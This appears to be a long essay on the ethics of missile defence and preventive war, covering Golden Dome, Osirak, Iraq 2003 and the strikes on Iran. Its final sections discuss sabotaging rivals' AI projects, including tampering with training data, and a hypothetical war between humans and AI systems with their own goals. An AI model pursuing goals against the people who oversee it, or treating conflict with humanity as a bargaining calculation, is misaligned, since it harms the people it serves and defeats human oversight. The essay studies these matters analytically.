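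General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, said in September 2026 that its first stage would deter a limited attack by a rogue state or a "decapitation" strike, meaning a surprise attack on the country's leaders. El Cronista's *Golden Dome's first mission by 2028* reports that a second stage is due in 2035, and that Guetlein expects the program to cost about $185 billion by then. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that a system that did everything in Trump's order would cost $1.2 trillion over twenty years.

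Funding for Golden Dome is uncertain. The Pentagon asked for $17.5 billion for fiscal 2027 through a special budget bill and only about $400 million through its ordinary budget, according to Military Times' *US Army support for Golden Dome missile shield takes shape* (2026). In November, congressional appropriators cut the request in a draft bill, according to Lawrence's *Appropriators slash Trump's $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill* (2026). The programme's deputy director said the same week that work was continuing with the previous year's money, according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026).

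Russia and China have objected to the whole project. Reuters' *Russia and China scold the United States over 'Golden Dome' plans* quotes a joint statement from May 2026 in which they called it "an obvious threat to strategic stability". They complained that it aims to destroy missiles before launch and at every stage of flight, and argued that offensive and defensive weapons cannot be treated separately. The argument is sound, though neither government is disinterested. Russia has its own missile defences, China is reportedly enlarging its arsenal, and on the day of the statement Russia released footage of troops loading nuclear warheads onto mobile launchers.

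American officials answer mainly by describing what the shield is for. Guetlein's account of the first stage should be fairly reassuring, because protecting leaders, like protecting missile silos, preserves the ability to retaliate after a surprise attack. But Trump's order goes much further than the first stage. Lamb and Grego argue that rivals plan for what a shield might become, so an expensive, very ambitious programme can provoke them even if it never works. Brookings' *The right dome for America* (2026) also warns of an arms race without the promised protection.

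New START, the last agreement limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026, so no treaty now limits what either side may build in response. Russia and China blame Washington for that, while American critics of an extension say the United States must be free to respond to China's build-up. When Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (Xinhua, 2026) does not mention missile defence. The leaders set no date for the dialogue and announced no arms-control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

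### Does a shield wrong the people it exposes?

Interceptors don't threaten to kill anyone, as missiles aimed at a city do, but a state that builds them may remove something that was keeping its rival's people safe. Removing a protection can also be wrong. A burglar's accomplice who cuts a family's alarm wire wrongs them even if he never enters the house.

Suppose instead that the burglar buys boots too thick for the family's dog to bite through. He has not harmed the dog or anything else they own. If he bought the boots for the burglary, they are part of a wrongful plan. A farmer who buys the same boots to protect himself from snakes wrongs nobody, even though the dog can no longer stop him either. The slate roofs are like the boots, since the lower village still has its torches. It has a right not to be attacked by its neighbours, but it is hard to believe that it also has a right that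 they keep their thatched roofs.

The family with the dog can call the police, but a state that loses its deterrent may have no other protection. In *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations*, McMahan (1986) argued that if the United States gave up nuclear deterrence, nuclear war would become less likely but Soviet domination more likely. He thought the change could still be worth making, because nuclear war would be so much worse. But a state that disarms chooses to risk domination, whereas a rival's shield imposes that risk on a state that hasn't chosen it. A shield also may not make nuclear war less likely, which was the benefit that McMahan thought could justify the risk.

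The exposed state has lost something valuable, but that doesn't mean it had a right to keep it. A nuclear deterrent usually works by threatening people who have done nothing to lose their own rights. Steven Lee, a philosopher who wrote about the morality of strategic defence in the 1980s, has described nuclear deterrence as hostage holding. A weak man might keep a violent neighbour away by locking the neighbour's children in his cellar. If the children escape, the man is in real danger, and the neighbour would wrong him by attacking. But the children don't wrong him by leaving, and anyone is entitled to help them. Interceptors over a city similarly help its people escape being held hostage.

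A defender of deterrence can reply that threatening civilians is less wicked than killing them, especially if the threat means that nobody dies. Dworkin (1985), in *Nuclear Intentions*, reports that Gregory Kavka and David Lewis treat the morality of a threat and the morality of carrying it out as separate questions, so a state might be permitted to threaten an attack that it may never carry out. Dworkin himself holds that carrying out a legitimate threat needs no further justification. If he is right, and if using nuclear weapons is forbidden, as he assumes for part of his argument, then threatening to use them cannot be legitimate.

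Even if a rival is permitted to threaten the cities of a shield's owner, it has only a liberty-right in Steinhoff's sense, which puts nobody under a duty to stay within range. A rival that aimed only at the owner's army would also have no claim that the army remain easy to hit. But it would then be losing a legitimate means of defence, and would have more reason to complain if the owner gave it nothing in return.

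Still, a shield's owner cannot take much credit for protecting its own civilians if it keeps its missiles aimed at the rival's cities. This weakens the moral case for Star Wars, which relied on the hope that protection would replace threats. *Ethics and strategic defense* (Lackey, 1989) collects American philosophers' contributions to that debate. A shield that replaces threats needs a different justification from one that frees only one side from them, because the second leaves the other side's civilians, including children, under threat.

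Those children also matter to what the owner owes. They were never holding anyone hostage, and a first strike from behind the shield would wrong them terribly. The builder's duty to reassure applies here too, and the owner can meet it by giving up some of its accurate missiles. If it scrapped enough of them that a first strike could destroy only half of the rival's warheads, 50 would remain and 41 would get through the shield. The owner would still have all nine interceptors to use against a stray launch or a small attack by someone else.

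### Shelters and rockets

Shelters affect the balance differently from interceptors. Nine interceptors stop nine warheads whether ten or 100 are coming, but a shelter saves roughly the same proportion of people in either case. If shelters halve the deaths, 100 warheads kill as many people as 50 would have without them, and retaliation by the ten left after a first strike kills as many as five would have. Shelters still reduce the deaths that a state able to strike first would suffer in retaliation, which is presumably why Fossedal and Graham also wanted civil defence. But they equally protect the victims of a first strike. Neither shelters nor interceptors give a country without missiles a way to attack.

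A shield can also replace an attack instead of making one safer. Israel first deployed Iron Dome in 2011 to shoot down short-range rockets, mostly from Gaza and Lebanon. *Defenses* gives reported success rates of 84 per cent in 2012 and 91 per cent in 2014, though critics dispute them. The philosopher Frances Kamm argues that because the system saves so many Israelis, it substantially weakens Israel's right to use force against Hamas in Gaza. Suppose rockets would kill 50 people, and bombing the launchers would save them but kill 40 bystanders. If interceptors stop nine rockets in ten, the bombing saves only five people and still kills 40, so it is much harder to justify, even though the shield makes it safer for the defender.

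Other commentators reply that Iron Dome is imperfect and that a state has a duty to protect its citizens from the rockets that get through. *Defenses* adds that a government may invest less in shields if having one reduces the force it may lawfully use. That is a good reason to be careful about the legal rule, but it doesn't make the deaths of 40 bystanders proportionate to saving five people.

Kamm's argument also bears on preventive attack. A state with a good shield has less to fear from waiting, so it will find it harder to show that a preventive strike is necessary. The nine interceptors could tempt their owner to strike first while weakening any justification for doing so.

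Calling a weapon "defensive" therefore does very little to show who is liable. An interceptor cannot occupy anyone's land, so it passes Jervis's mobility test, but it can be more useful than a tank to a state planning a first strike. A submarine's missiles sound much more threatening, yet if they are too inaccurate to hit a silo, they are of little use except for retaliation. To judge liability, we need to know what other forces the weapon would work with and what the people who control them intend to do.

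The crew of an interceptor base fire only at warheads already falling on their own country. If their leaders want to stop a stray missile, the crew are no more liable than people who dig shelters. But if the leaders are planning an unjust first strike and counting on the base to stop the retaliation, the crew are helping to make that strike possible. On McMahan's account, they might become liable even if they know nothing of the plan, provided they joined freely and would obey orders. They could answer that it is right to shoot down a warhead before it hits a city, whoever started the war. That is a good reason to stay at their posts once the warheads are in the air, but it would not excuse them for keeping the base ready if they knew what their leaders were planning.

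## How well have states that struck first judged the danger?

If the crew of an interceptor base can become liable because of their leaders' plans, a rival that wants to attack the base has to predict what those leaders will do. If it guesses wrong, it kills people who were not liable. The lower village runs the same risk when it guesses what the elders will do.

States have spies, satellites and months to deliberate when they guess at a danger, so their record gives some idea of how useful a permission to strike first would be. Three cases come up often: Israel's raid on an Iraqi reactor in 1981, the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003, and the strikes on Iran since June 2025. All three were preventive rather than pre-emptive. Silverstone makes this point about the arguments over Iraq and Iran in Carnegie Council's *The Enduring False Promise of Preventive War, with Scott A. Silverstone*.

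### Osirak, 1981

In the 1970s Iraq bought a research reactor, usually called Osirak, which French engineers built outside Baghdad. Iraq said it wanted the reactor for peaceful research. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, it had promised not to make nuclear weapons and had to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect its nuclear material. But the reactor's fuel was uranium enriched enough for a bomb, and the reactor could also produce plutonium, the other main bomb material. Menachem Begin's government in Israel believed that Iraq would use the reactor to make bombs and attack Israel with them. It had some reason for alarm, since Iraq had never recognised Israel and Saddam Hussein had invaded Iran in September 1980.

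On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor before Iraq had started it, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French technician. Bombing a working reactor could have spread radioactive material, so a later raid might have endangered many more people. Dipert (2006), in *Preventive War and the Epistemological Dimension of the Morality of War*, counts this danger among the facts that decide whether the raid was justified, along with the risk of escalation and the likelihood that Iraq would eventually have launched an unjust nuclear attack.

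The UN Security Council unanimously condemned the raid twelve days later. In Resolution 487 it called the attack a clear violation of the Charter, recognised Iraq's right to a peaceful nuclear programme and said Iraq was entitled to redress. It also called on Israel to open its own nuclear facilities to the IAEA. Later assessments have been more favourable. Dipert reports that most observers, including Walzer, have thought the raid justified, and an article on History News Network calls it "undoubtedly wise", whatever its legal status.

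The historical evidence gives less support to that confidence. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer used Iraqi sources and concluded that the raid triggered a covert weapons programme that had not existed before. The raid also closed off the plutonium route, so Iraq had to enrich uranium in secret, which was slower and harder. The programme was badly run, but within a decade it had brought Iraq to the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability. The 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended the programme.

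Saddam had no bomb when he invaded Kuwait in 1990, but the raid deserves credit for that only if he would otherwise have had one. If Iraq would have made bombs with Osirak, Israel gained valuable time. If the French engineers and the inspectors would have noticed any attempt to do so, the raid left Israel facing a programme that outsiders couldn't see instead of a reactor they could watch. Braut-Hegghammer's findings make the second possibility hard to dismiss.

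They also make it hard to show that the ten soldiers were liable. Under McMahan's conditions, the soldiers were liable only if their leaders were about to order an unjust attack. A ruler who might one day want a bomb, and might one day use it, is not close to giving that order. The French technician had not agreed to obey any such order, so his death could be justified only as a lesser evil.

### Iraq, 2003

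Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran and its own Kurdish population in the 1980s. The ceasefire after the 1991 war required it to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear programmes, and by 2002 it said it had nothing left. President George W. Bush's administration believed Iraq still had chemical and biological weapons, was rebuilding its nuclear programme, and might give weapons to terrorists.

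The Bush administration's 2002 strategy promised to act against emerging threats "before they are fully formed". Cook notes in *Ethical and Legal Dimensions of the Bush "Preemption" Strategy* that Colin Powell, the Secretary of State, later tried to narrow this, writing that pre-emption applied only to groups that cannot be deterred, such as terrorists. Iraq was a state with cities, an army and a ruler who wanted to survive, so on Powell's reading the strategy did not cover the war the administration had just started there.

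UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and had found no stockpiles when they left in March 2003, ahead of the invasion. The American-led Iraq Survey Group then searched the country and found no chemical weapons apart from a small number of old, abandoned munitions. Its head, Charles Duelfer, concluded in a 2004 report that Iraq had destroyed its stockpile and ended its nuclear programme in 1991, though Saddam had hoped to recover his weapons once sanctions ended.

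Duelfer also explained why a disarmed country had behaved as if it were hiding something. Saddam wanted the UN to believe that his weapons were gone so it would lift the sanctions, but he also wanted Iran, which he had fought for eight years, to suspect that he still had some. He therefore stayed ambiguous to deter Iran, and this helped persuade Washington that he was still armed.

A state can misjudge a threat and still have been reasonable. Dipert thinks it was highly rational in 2003 to believe that Iraq had chemical weapons, although it had none. But he is not convinced that chemical weapons alone were a grave enough threat to justify war, and he thinks the evidence for biological or nuclear weapons almost certainly fell short. If he is right, a careful government could have seen before the invasion that this case for war was too weak.

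Luban (2004), in *Preventive War*, notes that leaders can argue honestly for a war on evidence that turns out to be false, or dishonestly on a claim that happens to be true. Relying on a Carnegie Endowment study, he says that American leaders did not present the evidence on Iraq in good faith, a problem that better intelligence would not have fixed.

After the invasion, the stated test also began to shift. *Preemption, Prevention and Predation* (Shue 2005) describes an interview in which John Bolton, a senior State Department official, said that whether Iraq had possessed the weapons "isn't really the issue". Bolton pointed to the capability Iraq had sought and the scientists it had kept. Shue guesses that at least half the world's governments employ scientists who could build nuclear weapons. No inspection could have cleared Iraq by that standard, because Iraq would still have had the scientists.

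The invasion removed a murderous ruler and ensured he would never rearm. But the weapons it was supposed to eliminate did not exist, and more than 100,000 Iraqi civilians died in the war and the violence that followed. Iraqi conscripts who died in the first days could not have been liable for a threat from weapons their country didn't have. Someone might still defend the war as a rescue of Iraqis from Saddam, but that would be a different justification, and the number of Iraqis who died would count heavily against it.

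### Iran since June 2025

Iran enriched uranium at Natanz and inside a mountain at Fordow. It said it wanted the uranium for energy, medicine and research, and denied seeking a bomb. In a 2015 agreement, it accepted close inspection and limits on enrichment in return for relief from sanctions. Donald Trump took the United States out of the agreement in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits the following year.

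According to the IAEA, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent by mid-June 2025. Power stations usually need less than 5 per cent and weapons typically use about 90, but uranium at 60 per cent has already been through most of the work needed to reach 90. On 12 June the IAEA's board found that Iran had broken its obligations to inspectors. Israel attacked the next day. Blunt (2025) recounts in *Do states have a right to pre-emptive self-defence?* that the strikes killed politicians, military personnel and nuclear scientists, and that about a week later the United States bombed the most heavily fortified sites.

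The uranium and the breach are matters of record, but whether Iran had decided to make a weapon is not. Benjamin Netanyahu, the Israeli prime minister, said that Iran had begun turning its uranium into weapons and could have a bomb within a year, perhaps within months. But in March the US Director of National Intelligence had told Congress that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that its supreme leader had not authorised one. Days after the attack, the head of the IAEA said his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build one. Netanyahu may have had better information, but outsiders could not check it.

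Claims about what the strikes achieved also need care. Trump said they had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear capacity. A leaked early American intelligence assessment estimated that they had set back Iran's nuclear program by a few months, and the Pentagon later estimated up to two years. The damage was serious, but Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA, and inspectors could no longer confirm where the enriched uranium was. *What Counts as a War of Self-Defence?*, from Gildea's philosophy podcast, recounts how Trump was explaining in March 2026 why he had started another war with Iran. If one aim of that war was to keep Iran from getting nuclear weapons, then even the government that had called the 2025 strikes a complete success did not believe they had ended the threat.

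The case for striking Iran is much better than the case for invading Iraq, because Iran's uranium existed. Blunt, who ends up doubting the strikes, explains what Israel had to fear. Israel is so small that a few medium-sized nuclear weapons could kill millions of people and leave it unable to defend itself. Even unused, they would offset Israel's own unacknowledged arsenal, and Israel might then face a conventional war against its neighbours at a possibly fatal disadvantage. Iran's leaders had also called for Israel's destruction and armed groups that attacked it. A government with a duty to protect its people could reasonably think it should act before Iran had a bomb, since afterwards it might be unable to.

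Blunt replies that Iran was not about to attack anyone and that the 2015 agreement had shown that diplomacy had some chance of working. American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet again two days after Israel struck. He also points out that Iran did not threaten the existence of the United States, so the argument in Israel's favour does not automatically apply to its ally.

David Rodin, whom Gildea interviewed about the 2026 war, has a deeper objection. He thinks a person keeps his rights until he takes a wrongful step that begins a violation of someone else's. That step can come long before the harm. If a man pulls the lever of a machine that will kill you in a year, and you can stop it only by using force on him now, you may use that force. But suppose you are having an affair with the wife of a violently jealous man. He is looking through some papers and is about to find a letter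 that reveals the affair. You are nearly certain that he will then try to kill you. Rodin thinks you may not kill him first, because he has only looked through some papers.

Supporters of the war can say that Iran had already taken steps toward an attack, since it had threatened its enemies and was enriching uranium. Rodin answers with what he calls the *conspiracy paradox*. Suppose that declaring an intention to attack and preparing to do it is wrong enough to justify a strike. A state with a published doctrine of preventive war has done both, so its enemy may strike it first. But then the enemy's preparations were justified, so they can't be the wrong that justifies a strike against it.

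A state could escape the paradox by saying that it will attack only those who are planning an unjust attack, and that its plan is therefore defensive while its enemy's is not. On McMahan's account that difference matters, and the question becomes who first planned something wrongful. Rodin thinks old enemies can rarely answer this question, because each can plausibly see itself as the defender. That is a strong reason to distrust a state's own answer, but it doesn't show that the question never has an answer.

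He allows necessary and proportionate force against the attacks Iran has sponsored on Israel and American troops. For a larger war, he would want evidence that Iran had nuclear weapons or was very close to having them, and that it was very likely to try to use them. He says there was none. He also finds the aims of the 2026 war unclear. Its defenders sometimes speak of changing the regime and sometimes of stopping a bomb, and nobody can judge whether a war is necessary or proportionate without knowing its aim.

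Rodin also argues that war was not the only way to get limits and inspections, because the 2015 agreement had already secured both. Critics of the agreement answer that some limits would have expired and that it had collapsed by 2025. But the United States had withdrawn from it, and a state that abandons a less forceful remedy has a weak case for claiming that only force is left. This objection is weaker against Israel, which never signed the agreement, although its government had campaigned against it.

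### Letting the threatened state decide

In each of these cases the frightened states judged their own evidence. Luban thinks that a general permission to strike on that basis would be a mistake. Reasonable people read uncertain evidence differently, and people in great danger seldom reason well. Even the leaders of the feared state may not know what they will do in five years. Once a war has started, nobody will find out whether the prediction was right. These problems arise even when everyone is honest, and such a permission also spreads fear.

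Luban makes an exception for *rogue states*. When one poses a grave threat, he would let the threatened state strike before an attack is imminent. His model is Germany in the 1930s. Hitler had praised aggression and violence from the start of his career and had practised both, and his rearmament and his march into the demilitarised Rhineland should have made his intentions plain years before the Munich agreement of 1938. Luban excludes threats to prosperity and dangers that the other state did not create deliberately. He also would not let third parties start a preventive war on someone else's behalf.

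Restricting preventive attack to the threatened state probably rules out the invasion of Iraq, as Luban recognises, because whatever danger Saddam posed was mainly to his neighbours. The restriction also weakens the American case for bombing Iran in 2025, but leaves the Israeli case open.

Israel's raid on the Osirak reactor is a harder case for him. Israel had the most to fear, Saddam was a violent ruler who had just started a war, and the reactor might have helped him make bombs. The raid therefore fits the exception fairly well, yet it may have created the weapons programme it was meant to prevent. A test based on a regime's character can correctly identify a dangerous ruler without showing that he has decided to attack, or that bombing him will make him less dangerous.

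The label "rogue state" is also open to dispute, since Shue points out that in practice it means whatever government the frightened state calls one. When he wrote, he knew of no government in power, including those of Iran and North Korea, that was firmly committed to attacking the United States no matter what the United States did. Record adds in *Nuclear Deterrence, Preventive War, and Counterproliferation* that no rogue state has ever used weapons of mass destruction against an enemy able to retaliate devastatingly. Saddam gassed Iranians and Kurds, who could not retaliate in that way. Israel can, so even a hostile Iran with a nuclear bomb might not use it. Deterrence does not answer Blunt's worry about a conventional war once Iran has the bomb, but it does make a nuclear attack, the outcome people fear most, less likely.

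### Asking permission and answering afterwards

Buchanan and Keohane (2004), in *The Preventive Use of Force*, propose that a state that fears attack should not decide alone whether to strike first. It would first make a contract with a diverse group of states, present its evidence to the Security Council, and agree in advance to an impartial review after the attack. The reviewers would check whether its statements were accurate and its force proportionate, and it would face penalties if they found against it. States that had opposed a strike would also be held accountable if events proved them wrong. If the Council blocked the strike, the government could take its case to a coalition of democratic states with similar rules.

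They suggest several ways to give the review some force. The attacker could put money aside in advance, as Iran and the United States did when they settled the hostage crisis in 1981. If the reviewers found an invasion unjustified, the occupier would lose much of its freedom to decide how to run the occupied country. The Council could also agree beforehand to treat votes on the review as procedural matters, which permanent members cannot veto.

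Iraq suits the proposal best. The United States took its evidence to the Council, failed to win authorisation, and invaded anyway. Duelfer's findings would have given reviewers what they needed for the comparison, and officials who expected it might have chosen their words more carefully in 2002. But the scheme works only on governments that join it. Nobody could have forced the United States to put money aside before the invasion or to accept a verdict afterwards.

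A public hearing in 1981 would have warned Iraq of the raid, and Iraq could have strengthened its air defences or hurried to start the reactor. The hearing might also have led France to offer stricter controls, which would have been a better outcome than the raid. Whether the delay would have been worth the risk depends on how close Iraq was to a bomb, and Braut-Hegghammer's work suggests that it was not close.

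Osirak also shows how a later review could go wrong. The raid helped to bring about the extensive secret weapons programme that inspectors discovered in Iraq in 1991. Reviewers who knew only that the programme existed might have concluded that Israel had been right, and penalised the states that had condemned the raid. Anyone assessing the strikes on Iran could make the same mistake. If Iran builds a bomb in the next few years, that will not prove that it was already going to build one in 2025.

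Before the attack, though, a hearing on Iran could have been valuable. Other governments could have compared Netanyahu's evidence with the American assessment and the inspectors' reports, and asked him to explain the difference.

Steven Lee, in *Preventive Intervention After 9/11*, doubts that such procedures can justify permitting states to strike first. He thinks a rule against using force first works because it draws a bright line. A rule with exceptions would depend on controversial judgments about danger, and restrictions can reduce the bias in those judgments but not remove it. His objection seems right about the coalition of democracies, whose members may be the attacker's closest friends, but it is less persuasive against a body that includes governments with no reason to share the attacker's fears.

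Authorisation has another limit. McMahan agreed with nearly all of the political scientist Michael Doyle's similar proposals, but objected that Doyle's criteria left out whether the people under attack had done anything to make themselves liable. A UN vote may show that the evidence is good, but it can't make a conscript responsible for a plan that does not exist.

### How certain would a striker have to be?

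Dipert thinks the usual objections to preventive war are really objections to acting without knowledge. He imagines a nation that knows, with the certainty of a mathematical proof, that another is preparing to attack it unjustly in two years. Many people would die if it waited, and only striking first would prevent the attack. He says striking now would be permissible and probably obligatory. Like McMahan, he thinks imminence matters mainly as evidence, since people usually learn more by waiting.

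He sums up the considerations in a rough formula:

justification for striking ∝ probability of attack × harm × danger of waiting

This resembles Vattel's ratio but improves on it in two ways. It includes the harm from delay, and it sets a minimum for each factor, so a government can't justify a war by citing a tiny chance of an enormous catastrophe. The evidence of the enemy's hostility and weapons must be overwhelming, or "all but certain". The striker must also have good reason to trust its sources, namely that they have usually been right before.

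Dipert is optimistic that some states will pass this test. Rulers once went to war over a letter reporting that the enemy had attacked a distant province, and the letter could be a forgery. If those wars were justified, he argues, a modern state may sometimes have better evidence of a future attack than those rulers had of a past one. But satellites and intercepted calls are best at revealing what already exists, and an attack several years away may depend on a decision that nobody has yet made. Shue notes that American intelligence failed to foresee the collapse of the Soviet Union after decades of expensive spying, and that even visible preparations mislead. In October 1973 Henry Kissinger raised the alert level of American nuclear forces only as a signal, and Moscow could have mistaken it for preparation to attack.

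Dipert ran computer simulations to find out how much error a policy of prevention could tolerate. In them, two players repeatedly chose whether to attack each other. Some players only answered an attack with an attack. Others also struck first when the opponent was going to attack within the next move or two, though they sometimes struck by mistake. The preventive players often did better, and with some settings total destruction fell. But when mistakes went much above 10 per cent, destruction rose for both sides. Dipert suggests that a striker would need to be about 90 per cent accurate, though he admits that the figure depends heavily on the pay-offs.

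The simulation's program could look up the opponent's coming moves for its preventive players, which no government can do. Even 90 per cent accuracy also leads to many mistaken strikes when aggressors are rare. Suppose that 1,000 states acquire powerful weapons and 50 of them will use them in an unjust attack. An intelligence service that classifies 90 per cent of each group correctly will flag 45 of the aggressors and 95 of the 950 peaceful states. If their neighbours strike every flagged state, about two strikes in three will hit a state that was never going to attack. To reduce the share of mistaken strikes to one in ten, the service could wrongly flag only five peaceful states.

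To catch such errors, Dipert suggests that a state treat failure to convince friendly governments, especially those with their own intelligence services, as strong evidence that its case is too weak. By this test, the American assessment of Iran in June 2025 should have made Israel doubt its case. Iraq shows the test's weakness. Dipert counts French, German and Mexican opposition against the invasion, but thinks support from Britain, Italy, Spain and Poland probably satisfied his condition. All four supported a case for war whose central claims were false. Agreement between allies is weak evidence if they have read the same reports or want to please the same partner.

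Knowledge is also probably not the whole problem. In Rodin's example of the jealous husband, the lover is almost certain of the danger and is still not permitted to kill. Dipert's own examples don't quite answer this challenge, because in each one the target has already done something. His belligerent neighbour has attacked before, has sworn to do so again and has just taken delivery of a mortar. His terrorists have a plot, and even his nation with perfect foresight sees an enemy that is already preparing. It is easier to believe that the target may be killed for what he has done than because somebody has predicted his behaviour.

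### What three famous cases leave out

These cases don't show how often states misjudge a distant danger. People discuss Iraq because it went badly wrong, and Osirak because both sides think it supports their argument. Israel might have judged the danger correctly in a less famous case. In 2007 it destroyed a building in the Syrian desert that the IAEA later concluded had very likely been a secret nuclear reactor, and no war followed. The article on History News Network counts that strike as wise too, though nobody knows what Syria would have done with the reactor.

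A list of strikes also omits the occasions when a state was afraid but held back. Dipert recalls that President Eisenhower rejected an attack on the Soviet Union in 1953, when it acquired the hydrogen bomb, mainly, it seems, because one attack could not remove the threat for good. But Eisenhower also believed, unlike almost all his advisers, that the Soviets could be deterred, and the war they feared never came. Restraint towards Germany in the 1930s, however, ended in catastrophe. To measure how well states judge these dangers, a historian would have to collect every case in which one state seriously feared another's growing power, and compare the fearful state's predictions with what happened.

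Even that would not be enough, because nobody can be sure what would have happened without the strike, as with the war over the Spanish throne that Vattel discussed. The political scientist Richard Betts, whom Steven Lee quotes, judged that past arguments for preventive war "have proved terribly wrong", but nobody has a reliable error rate. Dipert requires a state considering a strike to show that its sources have usually been right about such things, and hardly any government has a record that could show this for predictions of attacks that are years away.

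## What rights would others have against a protective AI?

The threat from a rival's AI project is harder for a government to assess than the threat from a rival's reactor. A government can photograph a reactor building and estimate when the reactor will start, but it has to predict what an AI system will be able to do before its training is finished, and who, if anyone, will control it afterwards. Some strategists nevertheless expect governments to attack rivals' AI projects.

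### Sabotage before a monopoly

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that if a state comes close to building superintelligence, meaning AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, its rivals will disable the project before it succeeds. They will do so because their survival is at risk whether or not the state can control the system. If it loses control, everyone is in danger. If it keeps control, it may gain what they call a strategic monopoly, enough power to dominate every other state. A state that expects its project to be disabled has a reason not to try, much as fear of retaliation has restrained states with nuclear weapons. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this situation *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, or MAIM.

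The builder's declared purpose makes no difference to this argument. Even if a government wanted superintelligence only to stop cyberattacks on its hospitals, it could lose control of the system, or a later government could use it for conquest.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of possible attacks that starts with spying. Next comes covert sabotage, in which insiders tamper with training data or hackers degrade a training run so that the system falls short of its builders' expectations. This is followed by open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, then missiles, then wider hostilities. They think missiles would probably be unnecessary. They also want states to agree not to bury their data centres deep underground, and compare this to the 1972 treaty on missile defences. A builder that made its computers impossible to attack would alarm its rivals for the same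 reason as a state that shielded its cities.

Most of this is a prediction about what states will do, and it doesn't show that they are permitted to do it. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, a state can expect sabotage if any rival *believes* that its project poses an unacceptable risk. But people keep their right not to be attacked even if a rival's mistaken belief leads to an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues do recommend keeping the threat of sabotage credible, because they think a race or an unenforceable treaty would be worse. Even if that is good policy, a technician killed in a strike on a data centre might have done nothing to become liable to attack.

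The danger of a monopoly gives rivals a fairly weak moral case. A state that is growing stronger and will keep control of its AI is in much the same position as the upper village, though its neighbours have more to complain about if it announces that it wants to dominate them. It can be hard to tell whether a state has announced this. In 2024 a US congressional commission called for a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the programme's stated goal as a strategic monopoly, but *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes the proposal as calling for "racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches the most competent people at most cognitive tasks. A rival would have to infer the wish to dominate from those words.

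The danger of losing control supports a stronger case, because it doesn't depend on what anyone will decide later. A builder that starts a process it may be unable to stop is already exposing other people to a risk of harm, and McMahan's reckless driver can become liable without meaning to hit anyone. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that before the first atomic test, scientists feared the bomb might ignite the atmosphere. The physicist Arthur Compton set three in a million as the highest acceptable risk, and the test went ahead because the calculated risk was lower. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in an AI race might accept a risk of 10 per cent or more rather than fall behind.

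With about eight billion people alive, a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone amounts to 800 million expected deaths. By that arithmetic, almost any attack that removed the danger would be justified. But a risk of three in a million still amounts to 24,000 expected deaths, so the same arithmetic could justify killing thousands of people over a risk that Compton was prepared to accept. Dipert's minimum for each factor would rule out an attack over such a small risk. A government would therefore need good evidence that the real risk was much larger, but nobody knows how to measure it.

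People who knowingly run an intolerable risk may be liable to having their project stopped, but stopping a computer rarely requires killing anyone. An electrician who maintains the computer's cooling pumps is hardly more responsible for the risk than the farmer who gives grain to the watch. When a company and its critics live under the same government, the critics can go to regulators and courts. Just as the night raid would be a crime if the valley had a magistrate, violence against the company or its staff would be an ordinary crime.

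A state that fears its rival will lose control of an AI can also take the gentler option of helping the rival keep control. Rendall and colleagues point out that no state benefits when another's superintelligence escapes. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. If a state had a good method for controlling AI but kept it secret while planning sabotage, it would find it hard to claim that the sabotage was necessary.

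### Would sabotage work?

An attack that wouldn't stop a project can't be justified as a way of stopping it. Rendall and colleagues think it is unclear whether cyberattacks could eliminate a rival's AI programme. They list David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute among the writers who disagree about this. His essay is about the changes MAIM would need to meet the conditions for deterrence.

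Missiles could destroy data centres, but the leading countries in AI are the United States and China, and both have nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either starting a war to stop the other from doing something that looks harmless. They cite a RAND Corporation working paper by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash on the risks of preventive attack in an AI race. They also expect many leaders to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction while it remains theoretical. But they allow that a government might risk nuclear war rather than accept a decisive disadvantage, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis. This would be especially likely if its rival's AI were plainly improving itself very quickly.

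If these critics are right, MAIM could fail as a deterrent and still cause a war. A builder might keep building because it thought its rival was bluffing, and discover its mistake only when the rival attacked.

Secret sabotage is less likely to start a war, and Hendrycks and colleagues consider it an advantage that some cyberattacks leave few signs. But secrecy prevents the review that Buchanan and Keohane wanted after a preventive attack, since nobody can examine whether the evidence justified an attack they don't know about. If the target is a protective system and its builder never discovers the tampering, the builder may also rely on a damaged system to protect people.

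Anyone considering a preventive attack should also ask whether the fear behind it is well founded. Rendall and colleagues say that China does not obviously talk or behave as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. Much of the lobbying that describes a race comes from the American technology industry, which has an interest in the policies that description supports. If the lower village had heard about the upper village's plans mainly from a spear seller, it would have a similar reason to check the claim before attacking.

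### When people and an AI fear each other

In these arguments, AI is only a weapon that a state might control or lose. But an AI might also act on its own goals, and people might then be in conflict with the AI itself. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, considers AI systems that have goals that conflict with ours, can plan around other people's decisions, and have roughly human-level power. He asks why such a conflict should lead to war, since war destroys some of what the two sides are fighting over.

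Suppose humans and AI want the same resources, each has an even chance of winning a war, and the war would destroy a fifth of the resources. Each side can expect to get 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 of the original total by fighting. Both would do better with any division that gave each more than 0.4.

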